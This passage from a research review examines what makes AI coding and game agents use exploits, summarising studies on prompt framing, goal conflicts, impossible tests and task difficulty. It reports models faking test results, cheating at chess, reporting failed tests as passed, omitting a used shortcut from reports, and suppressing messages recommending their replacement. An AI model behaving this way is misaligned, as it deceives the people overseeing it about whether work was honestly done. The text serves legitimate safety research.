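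where the sample is the first number and the sign is +1 if the average is above the ideal and −1 if it is below. A positive α means that the sample lies on the ideal side of the average. Of the 36 quantities with usable answers, 24 had a positive α, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the two sides were equally likely. Sivaprasad and colleagues conclude that the model's samples drift from what is likely towards what it represents as ideal.

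The individual answers are much weaker evidence for this. GPT-4's first number was 3.7 for calories in a day, 3.2 for hours of sleep in a night and 3.1 for minutes late to an appointment. In 28 of the 36 cases it was between 2 and 5. Since most of the averages were above 3 and most of the ideals were below the average, almost any small number counts as a shift towards the ideal. A program that answered "3" to every question would have a positive α for 26 of the 36 quantities, which is more than GPT-4 had. The model may simply have given a typical small number when told to be spontaneous.

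Their experiment with an invented hobby is better evidence, because it changes the ideal while keeping the numbers the same. The prompt listed 100 people's weekly hours of "glubbing". In one version each person also had a grade, which was better for more hours. In another the grade was better for fewer hours, and a third had no grades. The researchers ran each version 100 times. When they asked for the average, the model gave a figure close to the true one in all three versions, but when they asked for the first number that came to mind, its answers shifted significantly towards the hours that earned better grades.

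### Whether exploits come up less often than they occur

Applied to exploits, the product formula predicts that a model will propose them less often than they occur, as long as they count as bad in the context. Suppose that 2% of programmers with a failing test fake the result and the rest fix the function. Faking has a goodness of 0.05 and fixing has a goodness of 1. Leaving out C, the probability that faking comes to mind is

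0.02 × 0.05 / (0.02 × 0.05 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.1%

or about a twentieth of its frequency. In a security exercise, where the point is to find a way to fool the test runner, the ratings might be reversed. The probability is then 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05), or about 29%, although faking is no more common than before. The same formula predicts too few exploits in routine work and far too many where finding one is the ideal.

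The formula has the same form as the one Korbak and colleagues derived for reinforcement learning with a penalty, in which training multiplies an output's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward. This gives some reason to expect a human-like pattern in post-trained models, with reward in place of goodness. An exploit that training rewarded would count as good, whatever people thought of it. Sivaprasad and colleagues also found no correlation between GPT-4's values and people's values for the quantities they tested, so an option that seems plainly bad to a person may not have a low weight in the model.

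The prediction could also fail when the task is to imagine someone else's behaviour. An agent listing threats to a computer system has to describe what an attacker might do, and this seems to be when immoral options start to occur to people. If models resemble the visitors to the imaginary zoo, an exploit strongly associated with a type of task might come up even when it is obviously unsuitable, and the agent would then have to discard it.

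None of these studies counted exploits, so the prediction remains a hypothesis. It seems most plausible for routine jobs where the prompt doesn't suggest that the goal is to find a loophole.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly and almost never produces

A model can also fail to propose something for reasons unrelated to whether it is good. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) studied this with simple facts, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product. They asked whether models know more facts than their answers express, which requires one definition of knowledge that applies both to what a model knows internally and to what it expresses.

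Their definition starts from a question, its correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones. Some scoring method gives each answer a number. The model's knowledge of the fact is then

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

K is 1 when every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, which the researchers treat as perfect knowledge. The same formula works for any source of scores, so they could compare expressed and internal knowledge by changing only the scoring method.

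The researchers measured expressed knowledge with three scores: the probability that the model generates the answer, the same probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model replies "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. To measure internal knowledge, they trained a simple classifier to judge an answer from the model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes while it processes the question and answer. They trained the classifier on separate questions, taking care that it could not learn the test answers from them.

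The researchers ran the test on about 1,700 questions and three small models (7 to 9 billion parameters) from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. For each question, they randomly sampled 1,000 answers from the model and generated one more by always choosing the most probable next token. Another language model marked each answer right or wrong. If the known correct answer was missing, the researchers added it by hand before calculating K.

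One question was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine with the same code. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo Buses" a probability of almost zero, and it never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 attempts. Pairing each of two correct answers with each of four incorrect ones gave eight pairs. The generation probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, the true-or-false question five, and the classifier all eight, so the information was in the model even though its most likely answer was "BMW".

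The classifier found more knowledge than any of the expressed scores did for every model and every type of fact. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. Among the expressed scores, which don't require looking inside the model, asking the model whether an answer was true or false always revealed more knowledge than measuring how likely it was to generate that answer.

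In 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%. Some of these answers may still have had a small probability, since 1,000 samples will often miss an answer with a probability of 0.1%.

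These missing answers also limited how much selection could help. When the researchers used the classifier to pick the best of the 1,000 answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. When they added the correct answer by hand wherever it was missing, accuracy rose to 32.0%. The classifier would often have picked the correct answer if the model had proposed it.

Gekhman and colleagues studied facts, so applying their result to exploits is an inference. A question about a manufacturer has one correct answer, while a programming task may have many exploits, and an agent may have several chances to find one. Larger models may also have smaller gaps between what they know and what they express. But the study shows that knowledge can be missing from a very large sample of a model's outputs even without training against expressing it. If the same is true of exploits, 1,000 runs without one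 would be weak evidence that an agent lacks the know-how, and would not show that it had rejected the idea. The hand-added answers also suggest that a file or an error message could show an agent an exploit it would not have generated itself, just as the researchers gave the classifier answers that the model had not generated.

### Asking for one answer or for several

Post-training can make rare answers even harder to find. *PRISM* (2026) describes how post-trained models concentrate on a small set of familiar answers, a problem known as mode collapse. Sampling repeatedly from such a model mostly produces variations on the same answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typicality bias as one explanation. The people who judge outputs during post-training tend to prefer familiar text, and the model learns this preference.

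Mode collapse favors the most typical continuation, so it could make a model propose an exploit more often or less often, depending on the context. In corpus A, the invented corpus, an exploit comes next 40% of the time in challenge text and 0.01% of the time in ordinary text. A fully collapsed model trained on this corpus would hardly ever propose the exploit in ordinary work. In a challenge, it would propose the exploit nearly every time if the other 60% were divided among many different continuations, because the exploit would then be the most common one.

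In 2025, Zhang and colleagues proposed verbalized sampling as a way around mode collapse. Someone who repeatedly asks a model for a joke about coffee may keep getting the same one. With verbalized sampling, they ask for five jokes about coffee and the probability of each. The model might give one joke a probability of 0.35, another 0.25 and so on, and the software then draws a joke at random according to those probabilities. This produces jokes from a wider distribution than asking for one at a time, without changing the model.

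*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examines the same mismatch in models that stand in for survey respondents. A model may be able to describe how opinions vary in a population, but its answers as individual respondents vary far too little. The paper traces this to the probabilities the model gives individual tokens and links it to the post-training that teaches models to follow instructions.

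Asking for several answers seems to matter more than asking for probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured coverage, the share of possible answers that a model's list includes. When GPT-4o wrote up to 100 answers to simple questions, its coverage was 93% with a plain request for all the answers and 87% with a request that also asked for probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92% and 94%. Long lists also go far beyond the obvious answers, since GPT-4o's coverage with the plain request was only 48% when it stopped at ten.

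A list of possible plans is therefore a poor guide to what a coding agent will do. Suppose a developer asks for ten ways to get a set of tests to pass, with a probability for each, and the model includes fooling the test runner at 2%. The model wrote that figure in answer to a request for a list. When the developer gives the agent the actual job, the context is different, and the agent could use the exploit much more or less often than 2% of the time.

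### What each way of asking measures

The same agent can therefore appear to know a great deal about exploits or never to think of them, depending on how someone asks.

| Way of asking | In the test runner example | What the answer measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise | Show the agent a finished solution and ask whether it fools the test runner | Know-how, with the exploit already in view |
| Explain | Ask how someone could fool the test runner | Know-how, if the agent is willing to answer |
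| List options | Ask for ten ways to get the tests to pass | What the agent can bring up when it is told to search widely |
| Act unprompted | Give the agent the job many times and count the exploits it proposes | The proposal distribution for that job |

Recognition needs the least from the model, and Beigi and colleagues relied on it in their direct questions. But with yes-or-no questions, a model that calls every solution an exploit will recognise all the real ones. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this problem by using a ranking, which gives the model credit only for scoring right answers above wrong ones. For exploits, a researcher could mix honest solutions with faked ones and check whether the model tells them apart.

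A model asked to explain an exploit must produce the exploit itself, although it can tell from the question what to look for. Failure to explain an exploit is harder to interpret than failure to recognize one, because the model may lack the know-how or may refuse to describe it. Asking the model to do both helps, because a model that declines to explain an exploit but reliably picks it out of a set of solutions evidently has at least some of the know-how.

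Asking a model for a list of options comes closer to measuring salience, particularly if the request does not mention loopholes. An exploit that comes first on most lists is more salient than one that appears only near the end of a list of 100. But a request for many options encourages the model to keep going after it has run out of ordinary ones. The long list gives some idea of which exploits are within the model's reach, and a safety team could use it to decide which ones to watch for.

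Only the fourth method estimates P(h | c) for the job itself. It takes many runs, but for a short factual answer researchers can sometimes avoid them by reading the model's probabilities directly, as Gekhman and colleagues did. This is harder for a plan, because the model can word the same exploit in countless ways, each with a tiny share of the total probability. Researchers can instead sample complete plans and group them by meaning, as Nakkiran and colleagues did with answers.

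Anyone who uses several of these methods on one model should start each test in a fresh conversation. Once a question has mentioned fooling the test runner, the idea is in the context, and later answers can't show whether it would have come up unprompted. Bear and colleagues took a similar precaution with people by asking one group for the averages and ideals and another for the first numbers that came to mind.

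## Experiments that change the framing, the role or the instructions

To find out what affects P(h | c), researchers can count exploits over many runs of a job, then change one part of the context and count again. The task, the tools, the flaw and the model stay the same, so a difference between the counts can't come from the model's know-how.

### One sentence in the prompt

Mouzouni applied this method to a small programming job. The agent had to write a simple function, such as one that sorts a list, and get it to pass five tests. A flaw planted in the test runner made it report a perfect score whenever a certain hidden file was present. The agent's standing instructions gave it a role, then one sentence that came in 37 versions, then a reminder to respect all rules and access policies. Some versions described the job as a puzzle with hidden clues or as a capture-the-flag contest, a security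 game in which players hunt for hidden text. Others promised a bonus, set a deadline or called the agent an elite engineer.

The paper has two versions. The one from April 2026 reported about 10,000 trials and claimed that recasting the goal reliably triggers exploits, with the effect appearing on four of seven models. The revision is more cautious. It counts 4,968 valid trials out of 7,400 attempted, and only 2 of its 144 comparisons survive correction for multiple testing. (At the usual 5% threshold, up to about seven of 144 comparisons would look significant by luck.)

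The clear effects are on Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. It pursued the shortcut in 0 of 150 baseline runs, 39% of runs with the puzzle frame and 34% with the capture-the-flag frame. When a sentence presented the job as a game but didn't invite the agent to search, it pursued the shortcut in 5 of 100 runs. When it was instructed to check for hidden files, with no mention of a game, it did so in 20 of 100. This is roughly what the calculation with cues in corpus A suggests, since talk of hidden clues is common in puzzles and rare in routine programming.

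None of the 2,250 runs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 were flagged. According to the April version, the model wrote the function correctly every time and never looked outside the project folder, whatever the prompt. Mouzouni suspects that its training keeps it within that folder. He doubts that it lacks the ability, because it solved all the programming tasks. But sorting a list is much easier than using a test runner to find a hidden file, and he doesn't report asking the model about the flaw directly, so it remains unknown whether GPT-4.1 knows how to exploit it.

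The revision describes all these figures as rates of seeking the shortcut, not relying on it, which is appropriate for a keyword count. The hidden file also seems to have been in place from the start. If so, even an agent that never looked for it would have received a perfect score.

The April version describes two runs step by step, and they show that the flag can cover very different behaviour. In a capture-the-flag run, the agent read the test runner's code, went straight to the hidden file, wrote a working function anyway and announced the flaw as its key finding. In a run whose prompt mentioned easter eggs, the agent found the same file and ran the tests. It then moved the file, checked its function with its own tests and reported success without mentioning the file. Mouzouni calls this concealment, but the agent could equally have been taking care to check that its function worked without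 the shortcut, and then written an incomplete report.

The effect also depends on how easily the agent can find and reach the shortcut. The April version tested three planted flaws on Claude Sonnet 4. A single routine command exposes one of them, and the agent tried to exploit it in 12 of 100 runs even with a plain software engineer's prompt, and in 68% of runs with the puzzle frame. With the puzzle frame, the agent tried to exploit the hidden file in 40% of runs and a setting buried in a structured configuration file in 2%.

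### Four explanations for the puzzle effect

In the April version, Mouzouni calls the pattern "task-frame alignment", meaning that an agent takes an action if it fits the task as the prompt defines it. Hidden files therefore become relevant when the prompt presents the job as a puzzle. He says the term describes the pattern and is not a mechanism, and he lists four mechanisms that could produce the same counts.

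The puzzle sentence might change the agent's goal, so that finding the hidden file counts as success. It might make the agent more likely to explore, and so to come across the file, without changing its goal. It might reduce the influence of the reminder about rules on what the agent does next. Or it might work at the level of tokens, because a word like "hidden" makes commands about hidden files more probable continuations.

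Everything a language model does passes through token probabilities, so a changed goal would show up there too. The token explanation is therefore separate from the others only if the effect depends on particular words rather than their meaning. A paraphrase that avoids those words would test this.

Researchers could separate exploration from a changed goal by showing every agent the hidden file at the start and explaining what it does. If the puzzle sentence mainly makes agents look around, it should then have little effect, because there is nothing left to find. If it changes the goal, agents given the puzzle sentence should still use the file more often than the others.

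A weakened rule is harder to tell from a changed goal, since both would leave a gap in that experiment. Researchers could try to separate them by repeating the rule just before the agent runs the tests. This should help if the rule has lost its influence in a long prompt, but not if the agent considers it irrelevant because its job is now to find hidden things. A rule that specifically puts hidden files off limits should help in both cases. Mouzouni also suggests looking inside the model, for instance with activation patching. Researchers copy internal values from a run with one prompt into a run with another to see which values produce the effect.

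The revised figures give some support to the exploration explanation. The invitation to search produced 20 flagged runs in 100 without the game, while the game without the invitation produced 5. But Claude Sonnet 4 had at most a stray flagged run when instructed in the April version to list every file on the system, which is also exploration. Perhaps an instruction to *check* hidden files implies that their contents matter to the job, while an instruction to list them doesn't. The sentences also differ in several ways, so none of these comparisons isolates the effect of one difference. Mouzouni proposes varying the word "puzzle" and the mention of clues separately.

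### Bonuses, deadlines and flattery

In the April version, bonuses, threats of dismissal, deadlines and descriptions of the agent as a genius all left Claude Sonnet 4 at 0% to 2%. This may not mean that these things don't matter, but the April version advises developers not to spend much effort guarding against them.

The study could not have detected a modest effect, because each sentence had only about 50 runs per model and the comparisons could resolve only differences of about 15 percentage points or more. If a bonus raised the rate from zero to 5%, fifty runs would contain no hits about 8% of the time and between one and four hits about 82% of the time, and none of those results could be told apart from chance. But a company that ran 10,000 such jobs would see about 500 of them try the shortcut. The null results do show that a bonus has a far smaller effect than the puzzle frame on this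 model and this task.

The effect of a bonus for a perfect score may also depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4 could easily write these functions honestly, so the bonus gave it no particular reason to prefer the shortcut. The same bonus could have more influence on a task where honest attempts keep failing.

### Twelve features at once

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, used a much larger design in *Propensity Inference*. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models in 11 simulated workplaces. In one workplace, the model picks out the messages that a chief executive needs to see, and one message recommends discontinuing the model. In another, it filters spam, and an alert about an AI system arrives among the emails. The researchers counted "unsanctioned behaviour", meaning actions that people in the situation would disapprove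 of, such as suppressing the message. Few of these actions are exploits that fool a test, but the study addresses the same question of which parts of the context make a model more likely to do something it was already able to do.

They varied 12 features. Six of them, which they call strategic, would matter to an agent that was weighing up consequences, such as whether it faces replacement, whether anyone will review its actions and whether the unsanctioned action would work. The other six include instructions about how independently to act, the amount of irrelevant material and the date. For every run, the researchers drew the value of each feature at random and independently of the rest, which allowed them to estimate the effects separately. They fitted a logistic regression:

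odds of unsanctioned action = exp(b + c₁(F₁) + c₂(F₂) + … + c₁₂(F₁₂))

The odds are the probability of the action divided by the probability of its absence. F₁ to F₁₂ are the values of the features, b sets the starting level for a particular model and workplace, and each value of a feature has its own fitted number c. If changing a feature raises its c by d, the change multiplies the odds by exp(d), which is the odds ratio.

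A rise from 1% to 2% changes the odds from 1:99 to 2:98, an odds ratio of about 2. A rise from 33% to 50% changes them from about 1:2 to 1:1, which is also a ratio of about 2, although the probability has risen by 17 percentage points instead of one. Rises from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both four points, but their odds ratios are about 5.2 and 1.2. Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios because making a rare action five times as common seems more important than making a common action slightly more common, and percentage points don't show this difference.

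Odds ratios also multiply if the features don't interact. Two features with odds ratios of 1.5 each give 2.25 together, which raises an action's probability from 1% to about 2.2%, or from 33% to about 53%. The formula works like the cue calculation in Bayes' rule, with the features as cues, but here the researchers measured the factors instead of deriving them from a corpus.

Four features had the largest effects: giving the model an explicit goal, setting up a conflict between its goal and what the people around it wanted, telling it not to do things humans would disapprove of, and telling it either to act independently or to consult people. AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, a summary of the study, puts the effect of goals and goal conflicts at roughly a factor of 1.5. The strategic features accounted for about half of what the 12 features could explain, and for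 most models the share was between 30% and 70%.

A factor of 1.5 is much smaller than the effect of the puzzle frame. The baseline in the puzzle experiment was zero, so its odds ratio can't be calculated, but if the true baseline was 1%, the rise to 39% corresponds to an odds ratio of about 63. The difference is partly due to averaging. The puzzle figure comes from one frame, chosen from 37 because it had the largest effect, on the model that responded to it most strongly. Järviniemi and colleagues pooled many models and workplaces, which vary widely. GPT-5, for example, did nothing unsanctioned in ten of the 11 workplaces. In the other, it had to flag a wrong decision while writing a review, and it failed to do so in 30% of runs.

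Some of the effect of goals may not reflect misbehaviour. In one workplace, a user asks the model to send an urgent email opposing a purchase, and Järviniemi and colleagues counted failure to send it as unsanctioned. Several Claude models often asked the user for clarification first, which is arguably sensible when the email conflicts with a decision the company has already made. When the researchers excluded this workplace and three other ambiguous ones, the effects of goals and goal conflicts shrank greatly for the more capable half of the models, but most other effects barely changed.

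In the same study, rephrasing the user's request had practically no effect, while changing the instructions on what to escalate had a large one. The researchers also varied the name of the label that models put around their reasoning, which has no bearing on the task and so could act only as a cue. One name, common in published tests of AI alignment, seemed to change the behaviour of the most capable models, but only slightly.

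### Whether the action would achieve anything

If an agent schemes to protect itself, its behaviour should depend on whether the scheme can succeed. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore varied whether the unsanctioned action could achieve its purpose. In the email workplace, for instance, the user's calendar might show a meeting with the recipient later that day, so withholding the email would not stop the recipient from getting the information.

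This made little difference. The researchers take it as some evidence that consequences drive unsanctioned behaviour less than "narratively salient aspects of the environment" do, meaning the details that stand out in the story. This fits what Shanahan and colleagues say about conversations that resemble tales of AI rebellion, since such tales usually give more prominence to the conflict than to whether the plan is feasible.

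They add two serious caveats. They don't know whether the models noticed that the action would be futile, or believed it. The comparison was also uneven, because the messages often described the conflict over several paragraphs, while the only sign of futility might be a detail such as a calendar entry. A model that gave great weight to consequences could still have missed that detail. A fairer test would make the conflict and the futility equally prominent and then ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether the action would work.

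"Salient" here describes the scene, not the exploit, but the two kinds of salience may be connected. One possible explanation AISI gives for the effect of goal conflict is that the conflict makes the opportunity to delete a message more salient, without the model having any goal of its own. Alternatively, the model may be pursuing its goal against the people it works for. Both explanations fit the counts, but they lead to different predictions about new situations. If the conflict only brings the idea to mind, any other text that points to the opportunity should have a similar effect, even when the model has nothing to gain.

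### Tuning a scenario until something happens

Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned behaviour in the first versions of their workplaces, so they had to modify the scenarios until some appeared, as other researchers in this field do. They warn that this can lead to circular analysis, in which researchers select a scenario because it shows a behaviour and then use the same scenario to explain that behaviour.

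In an invented example, researchers suspect that a threat of replacement makes a model misbehave, and they rewrite a scenario containing the threat until the model misbehaves 10% of the time. The threat actually has no effect. Each version of the scenario, with or without the threat, independently has a one-in-twenty chance of having wording that produces a 10% rate of misbehaviour, and otherwise the rate is zero. When the researchers remove the threat from the final rewrite and measure again, the rate will on average be a twentieth of 10%, or 0.5%. The threat appears to make misbehaviour twenty times as common, but only because the researchers stopped rewriting when the version with the threat reached 10%.

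To avoid this, Järviniemi and colleagues tested each modification on randomly chosen combinations of features and randomly chosen models, so they were not tuning the scenarios to one suspected cause. This protection is incomplete. For instance, three quarters of their runs included a goal conflict, so most of the feedback on their modifications came from scenarios with one. They consider this a minor problem. A larger problem is that the resulting scenarios are still unusual, and the Claude 4.5 models often wrote that they might be in a test. We can use the study to compare the effects of different features with some confidence, but not to estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary offices.

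The April version of Mouzouni's paper gives an example of how much tuning can matter. In early experiments without the reminder about rules, he gave Claude Sonnet 4 the role of a character who does anything to succeed. On one task, in a configuration he had optimised, the agent took the shortcut in 50 out of 50 runs. With similar wording, it took the shortcut on 8 of 30 different tasks, so the first result alone would have overstated the effect nearly fourfold.

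### Instructions for tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) counts exploits without using keywords or judges. It takes tasks from two established coding benchmarks and alters the tests so that they contradict the written description of the task. A correct solution must then fail, so any solution that passes has used a method the instructions rule out. The cheating rate is the share of solutions that pass, and the ideal score is zero.

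Zhong and colleagues compared four prompts on one version of a set of 103 short, difficult programming problems. All four prompts forbade changing the tests. The loosest told the model both to follow the description and to pass all the tests, which the altered tests make impossible. The second dropped the demand to pass. The third asked the model to look for flawed tests and said that a correct solution mattered more than passing them. The strictest told it to stop and explain the problem if it found a flawed test, and not to contrive code that would pass.

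GPT-5 and o3, both OpenAI models, cheated on more than 85% of the tasks with either of the two looser prompts. With the strictest prompt, o3 cheated on 33% and GPT-5 on 1%, down from 92%. The four prompts made no significant difference to how well the models did on the unaltered problems, so the strict wording didn't make GPT-5 worse at programming. Nothing suggests that it lost the knowledge of how to cheat either.

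The other set has 349 tasks from real software projects, where a solution may involve several files. The prompt's wording mattered much less there. On one version of these tasks, GPT-5 cheated on 54% with a strict prompt and 66% with a looser one, and Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% and 55%.

Zhong and colleagues got better results by letting the models request human intervention, which ended the run at once. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less. This is more than a change of framing, because it gives the models a new action. The result may also help to explain why the strictest prompt worked on the short problems. That prompt tells the model what to do with a bad test, so the model can finish the job honestly, which it couldn't do if the prompt only prohibited cheating.

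Newer results on prohibitions are less encouraging. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents three machine-learning tasks with a shortcut hidden in the data that improves the score on a public test set but fails on data the agents never see. In half the runs, the prompt included a rule against such shortcuts, but reward hacking fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. With the rule, GPT-5.4 hacked less often, four of the seven models showed no significant change, and DeepSeek V4 Pro hacked more often. Asking agents to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

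Ignorance can't explain this, because for six of the seven agents, at least 88% of the hacked runs contained signs that the agent had recognised the shortcut or doubted its method. The agent submitted the exploit anyway. The rule also didn't change the objective, which was to raise the public score until time ran out.

Odds ratios put these results on one scale:

| Change in the prompt | Model | Rate before and after | Odds multiplied by |
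|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle with hidden clues instead of a plain game (Mouzouni) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% → 39% | 12 |
| Strictest instead of loose wording, short problems (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 92% → 1% | 0.0009 |
| Strict instead of looser wording, software projects (Zhong and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 66% → 54% | 0.6 |
| The same | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% → 50% | 0.8 |
| Rule against invalid shortcuts (Prasad and colleagues) | GPT-5.4 | 62.2% → 37.8% | 0.4 |
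| The same | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% → 59.4% | 1.4 |

The rates count different things, from looking for a file to passing an impossible test, so only the broad pattern means much. GPT-5's 1% stands out, but it applies to only one kind of task. Zhong and colleagues found the strictest prompt by trying many wordings and keeping what reduced cheating. Järviniemi's team warned about the same kind of selection in the opposite direction. It could have made the prompt look slightly better than it is, but chance can't explain a fall from 92% to 1%.

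In other experiments, prohibitions also helped but were not enough. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports this for games. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports that prohibitions delayed and reduced reward hacking in reinforcement learning but did not prevent it.

### Whether a role works like a task

In the April version of Mouzouni's study, redefining the task affected Claude Sonnet 4 more than changing its role. Flattering roles such as "elite engineer" had almost no effect, while security roles such as penetration tester (someone paid to look for weaknesses in a system) led to exploit rates of 8% to 10%. The puzzle frame, which changes what counts as doing the job, led to a rate of about 40%. Similarly, in an early experiment, a character on its own produced no exploits in 50 runs, but the same character with permission to ignore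 the rules produced exploits in all 50.

These results suggest that a role matters mainly because of the job it implies. But the prompts for the security roles also told the agent to look for weaknesses or think like an attacker, so they combined a role with a task. Another model, o4-mini, showed the reverse order, with 18% for a role on an attacking team and 0% for the puzzle. None of the figures for roles remains statistically significant after the revised correction, so the order could be due to chance in both models.

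Roles can change what a model says. In the work that Andreas cites, models gave more true answers when the prompt attributed them to a careful professor. A professor's answers differ from other people's mainly in being right more often, so that role is strong evidence about the text to come. By contrast, "elite engineer" is weak evidence of whether a shortcut comes next, because writing about elite engineers includes both honest solutions and clever tricks. Every agent in the shortcut study also received a user message asking for a function that passes the tests, so the penetration tester's prompt combined a role that suggests exploits with an ordinary programming request.

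In the cue calculation, roles and tasks are the same kind of evidence and differ only in strength. An experiment could test this by combining each of two roles with each of two tasks. Suppose the model takes the shortcut 1% of the time as an engineer writing a function, the role of penetration tester triples the odds, and the task of finding weaknesses multiplies them by ten. If the two cues are independent, the model should take the shortcut about 23% of the time as a penetration tester looking for weaknesses. If the role matters only as evidence of the task, it should add nothing once the prompt states the task, and the rate should be about 9%, the same as for an engineer looking for weaknesses.

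## Experiments that change the task, the obstacles or the examples in view

Researchers can change more than the wording of an agent's context without altering the model or its knowledge. They can make the task easy or nearly impossible, place an exploit in plain view or several folders away, and show the agent other agents' solutions before it writes its own.

### A game the agent could not win

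In early 2025, Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI systems, told several models to win a game of chess against Stockfish, a leading chess program. Fortune (2025) reported that many of them cheated, either by letting Stockfish choose their moves or by overwriting the game's files. OpenAI's o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 were quick to cheat, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Fortune, did so when prompted.

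No language model of the time could beat a dedicated chess engine, as Popular Science's *AI tries to cheat at chess when it's losing* pointed out, so ordinary play was bound to fail. The study was an early hint that a hopeless task makes exploits more likely. But if every game was hopeless, the results can't show that hopelessness was the cause without a comparison with games the models could win.

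### Planted exploits that a program can detect

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* makes this comparison. It also counts exploits automatically, whereas a language model judged the chess transcripts. Its testbed, Hack-Verifiable TextArena, takes text versions of games such as Wordle and gives the agent a simulated set of folders containing planted exploits. Each exploit has a function h(observation, action), which equals 1 if the action triggers the exploit and 0 otherwise. Every action passes through the testbed's software, so a program can apply the function without anyone interpreting a transcript.

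There are four types of exploit. In single-player games, the agent can read a file containing the solution or use a bug in the game's code. In two-player games, it can read or edit its opponent's instructions.

The flags record what an agent did but are weaker evidence of why. Opening the solution file counts as an exploit even if the agent was only curious, and the standard instructions mention the files without specifying which are off limits. A weak model might also trigger a bug by accident. The researchers argue that most cases are deliberate, because the models often write in their reasoning that the plan is a cheat or an exploit before they carry it out.

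### Harder tasks

The researchers ran five models on three games at five levels of difficulty. They made Wordle harder by cutting the guesses from six to two, Tower of Hanoi by raising the number of disks from three to seven, and a sliding-tile puzzle by shuffling it more. For most models and games, the exploit rate rose steadily with difficulty. Each combination had only ten runs, so the overall trend is more reliable than the change from one level to the next.

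Making a task harder can lengthen the honest solution as well as reduce the chance of finding it. The shortest honest solution to Tower of Hanoi with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 127 for seven. A bug that allows forbidden moves therefore saves far more work at the hardest level. An agent might use it there because it can't solve the puzzle or because the honest solution is long, and counts of exploit use don't distinguish between these reasons.

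How hard a task is also depends on the model. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, found that reward hacking generally fell as models solved more problems, but could not rule out that the hacking had moved to harder tasks. A new model with a lower exploit rate on an old benchmark may therefore be just as likely to use exploits on tasks at the limit of its ability. Reward hacking was also far more common on problems with ambiguous descriptions, although only nine problems were ambiguous and 145 were clear.

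### What repeated failure changes inside a model

In *Breaking Bad*, Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) looked for an internal sign that a task is going badly. They had three models write stories, none involving cheating, about everyday tasks that went well or badly. They averaged each model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, separately over the two groups of stories. The difference between the averages is a direction in the space of activations, and they call a model's position along it "task badness". When they told the models that a fix had failed for the Nth time, task badness rose with N until about the tenth failure. It did not rise comparably with the number of seconds the test had taken.

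They then tracked task badness in one of the models, Qwen3.6-27B, as it worked on the impossible programming tasks that Zhong and colleagues designed. Over the ten turns before the model cheated, task badness rose from 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2%. However, 73% of those runs reached the level at which the model began cheating in other runs, so no fixed level triggers cheating.

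To test whether the link was causal, the researchers altered the model's activations. Subtracting some task badness cut the cheating rate from 97% to 39% on one task, and adding the same amount raised it from 41% to 87% on another. The model still recognised that the tests were impossible, but it kept trying honest fixes for longer after the subtraction and gave up on them sooner after the addition. The intervention apparently changed the model's readiness to cheat without changing its understanding of the task.

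The natural rise before cheating was only about a tenth of the amount the researchers added, so ordinary failures may have a much weaker effect. When they subtracted twice as much, cheating stopped, but largely because the model began to report failed tests as passed. The pattern was different in GPT-OSS-20B, where task badness was high in failing runs whether or not the model cheated.

### Rules, threats and unattainable targets

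*Hack-Verifiable Environments* also tested how instructions affect exploit use in Hack-Verifiable TextArena. Telling the agents to follow the rules lowered the exploit rate in all five models, and explicitly forbidding exploits lowered it further, but not to zero. Prompts that promised rewards and punishments, or said that another model would replace the agent if it failed, made little difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro used exploits less often under these prompts, and the paper does not explain why.

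Mouzouni likewise found that bonuses and threats of dismissal had little effect on an easy programming task. The games extend that evidence to some harder tasks. But the researchers varied threats and difficulty in separate experiments, so a threat could still matter when honest attempts keep failing.

Before designing their benchmark, Prasad and colleagues ran small pilot experiments that put pressure on agents doing machine-learning research. They told the agents that strong results were essential for a funding demonstration, and they set targets the agents could not reach. None of these runs produced clear cheating. The researchers suggest that open-ended work always leaves an agent another small, legitimate change to try. If so, an agent may be more likely to turn to an exploit when it runs out of legitimate ideas than when it merely falls short of a target.

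### How easily the agent can reach the exploit

In the puzzle experiments, agents more often tried flaws that were easy to find, but the flaws also differed in kind. Hack-Verifiable TextArena kept the exploit the same, a file with the answer to a Wordle game, and varied only how well the file was hidden. At the lowest level, the instructions gave the file's location. At the next, the agent had to list the contents of its own folder to see the file, and at the highest, the file was encrypted and placed among many others. The exploit rate fell as the file was better hidden.

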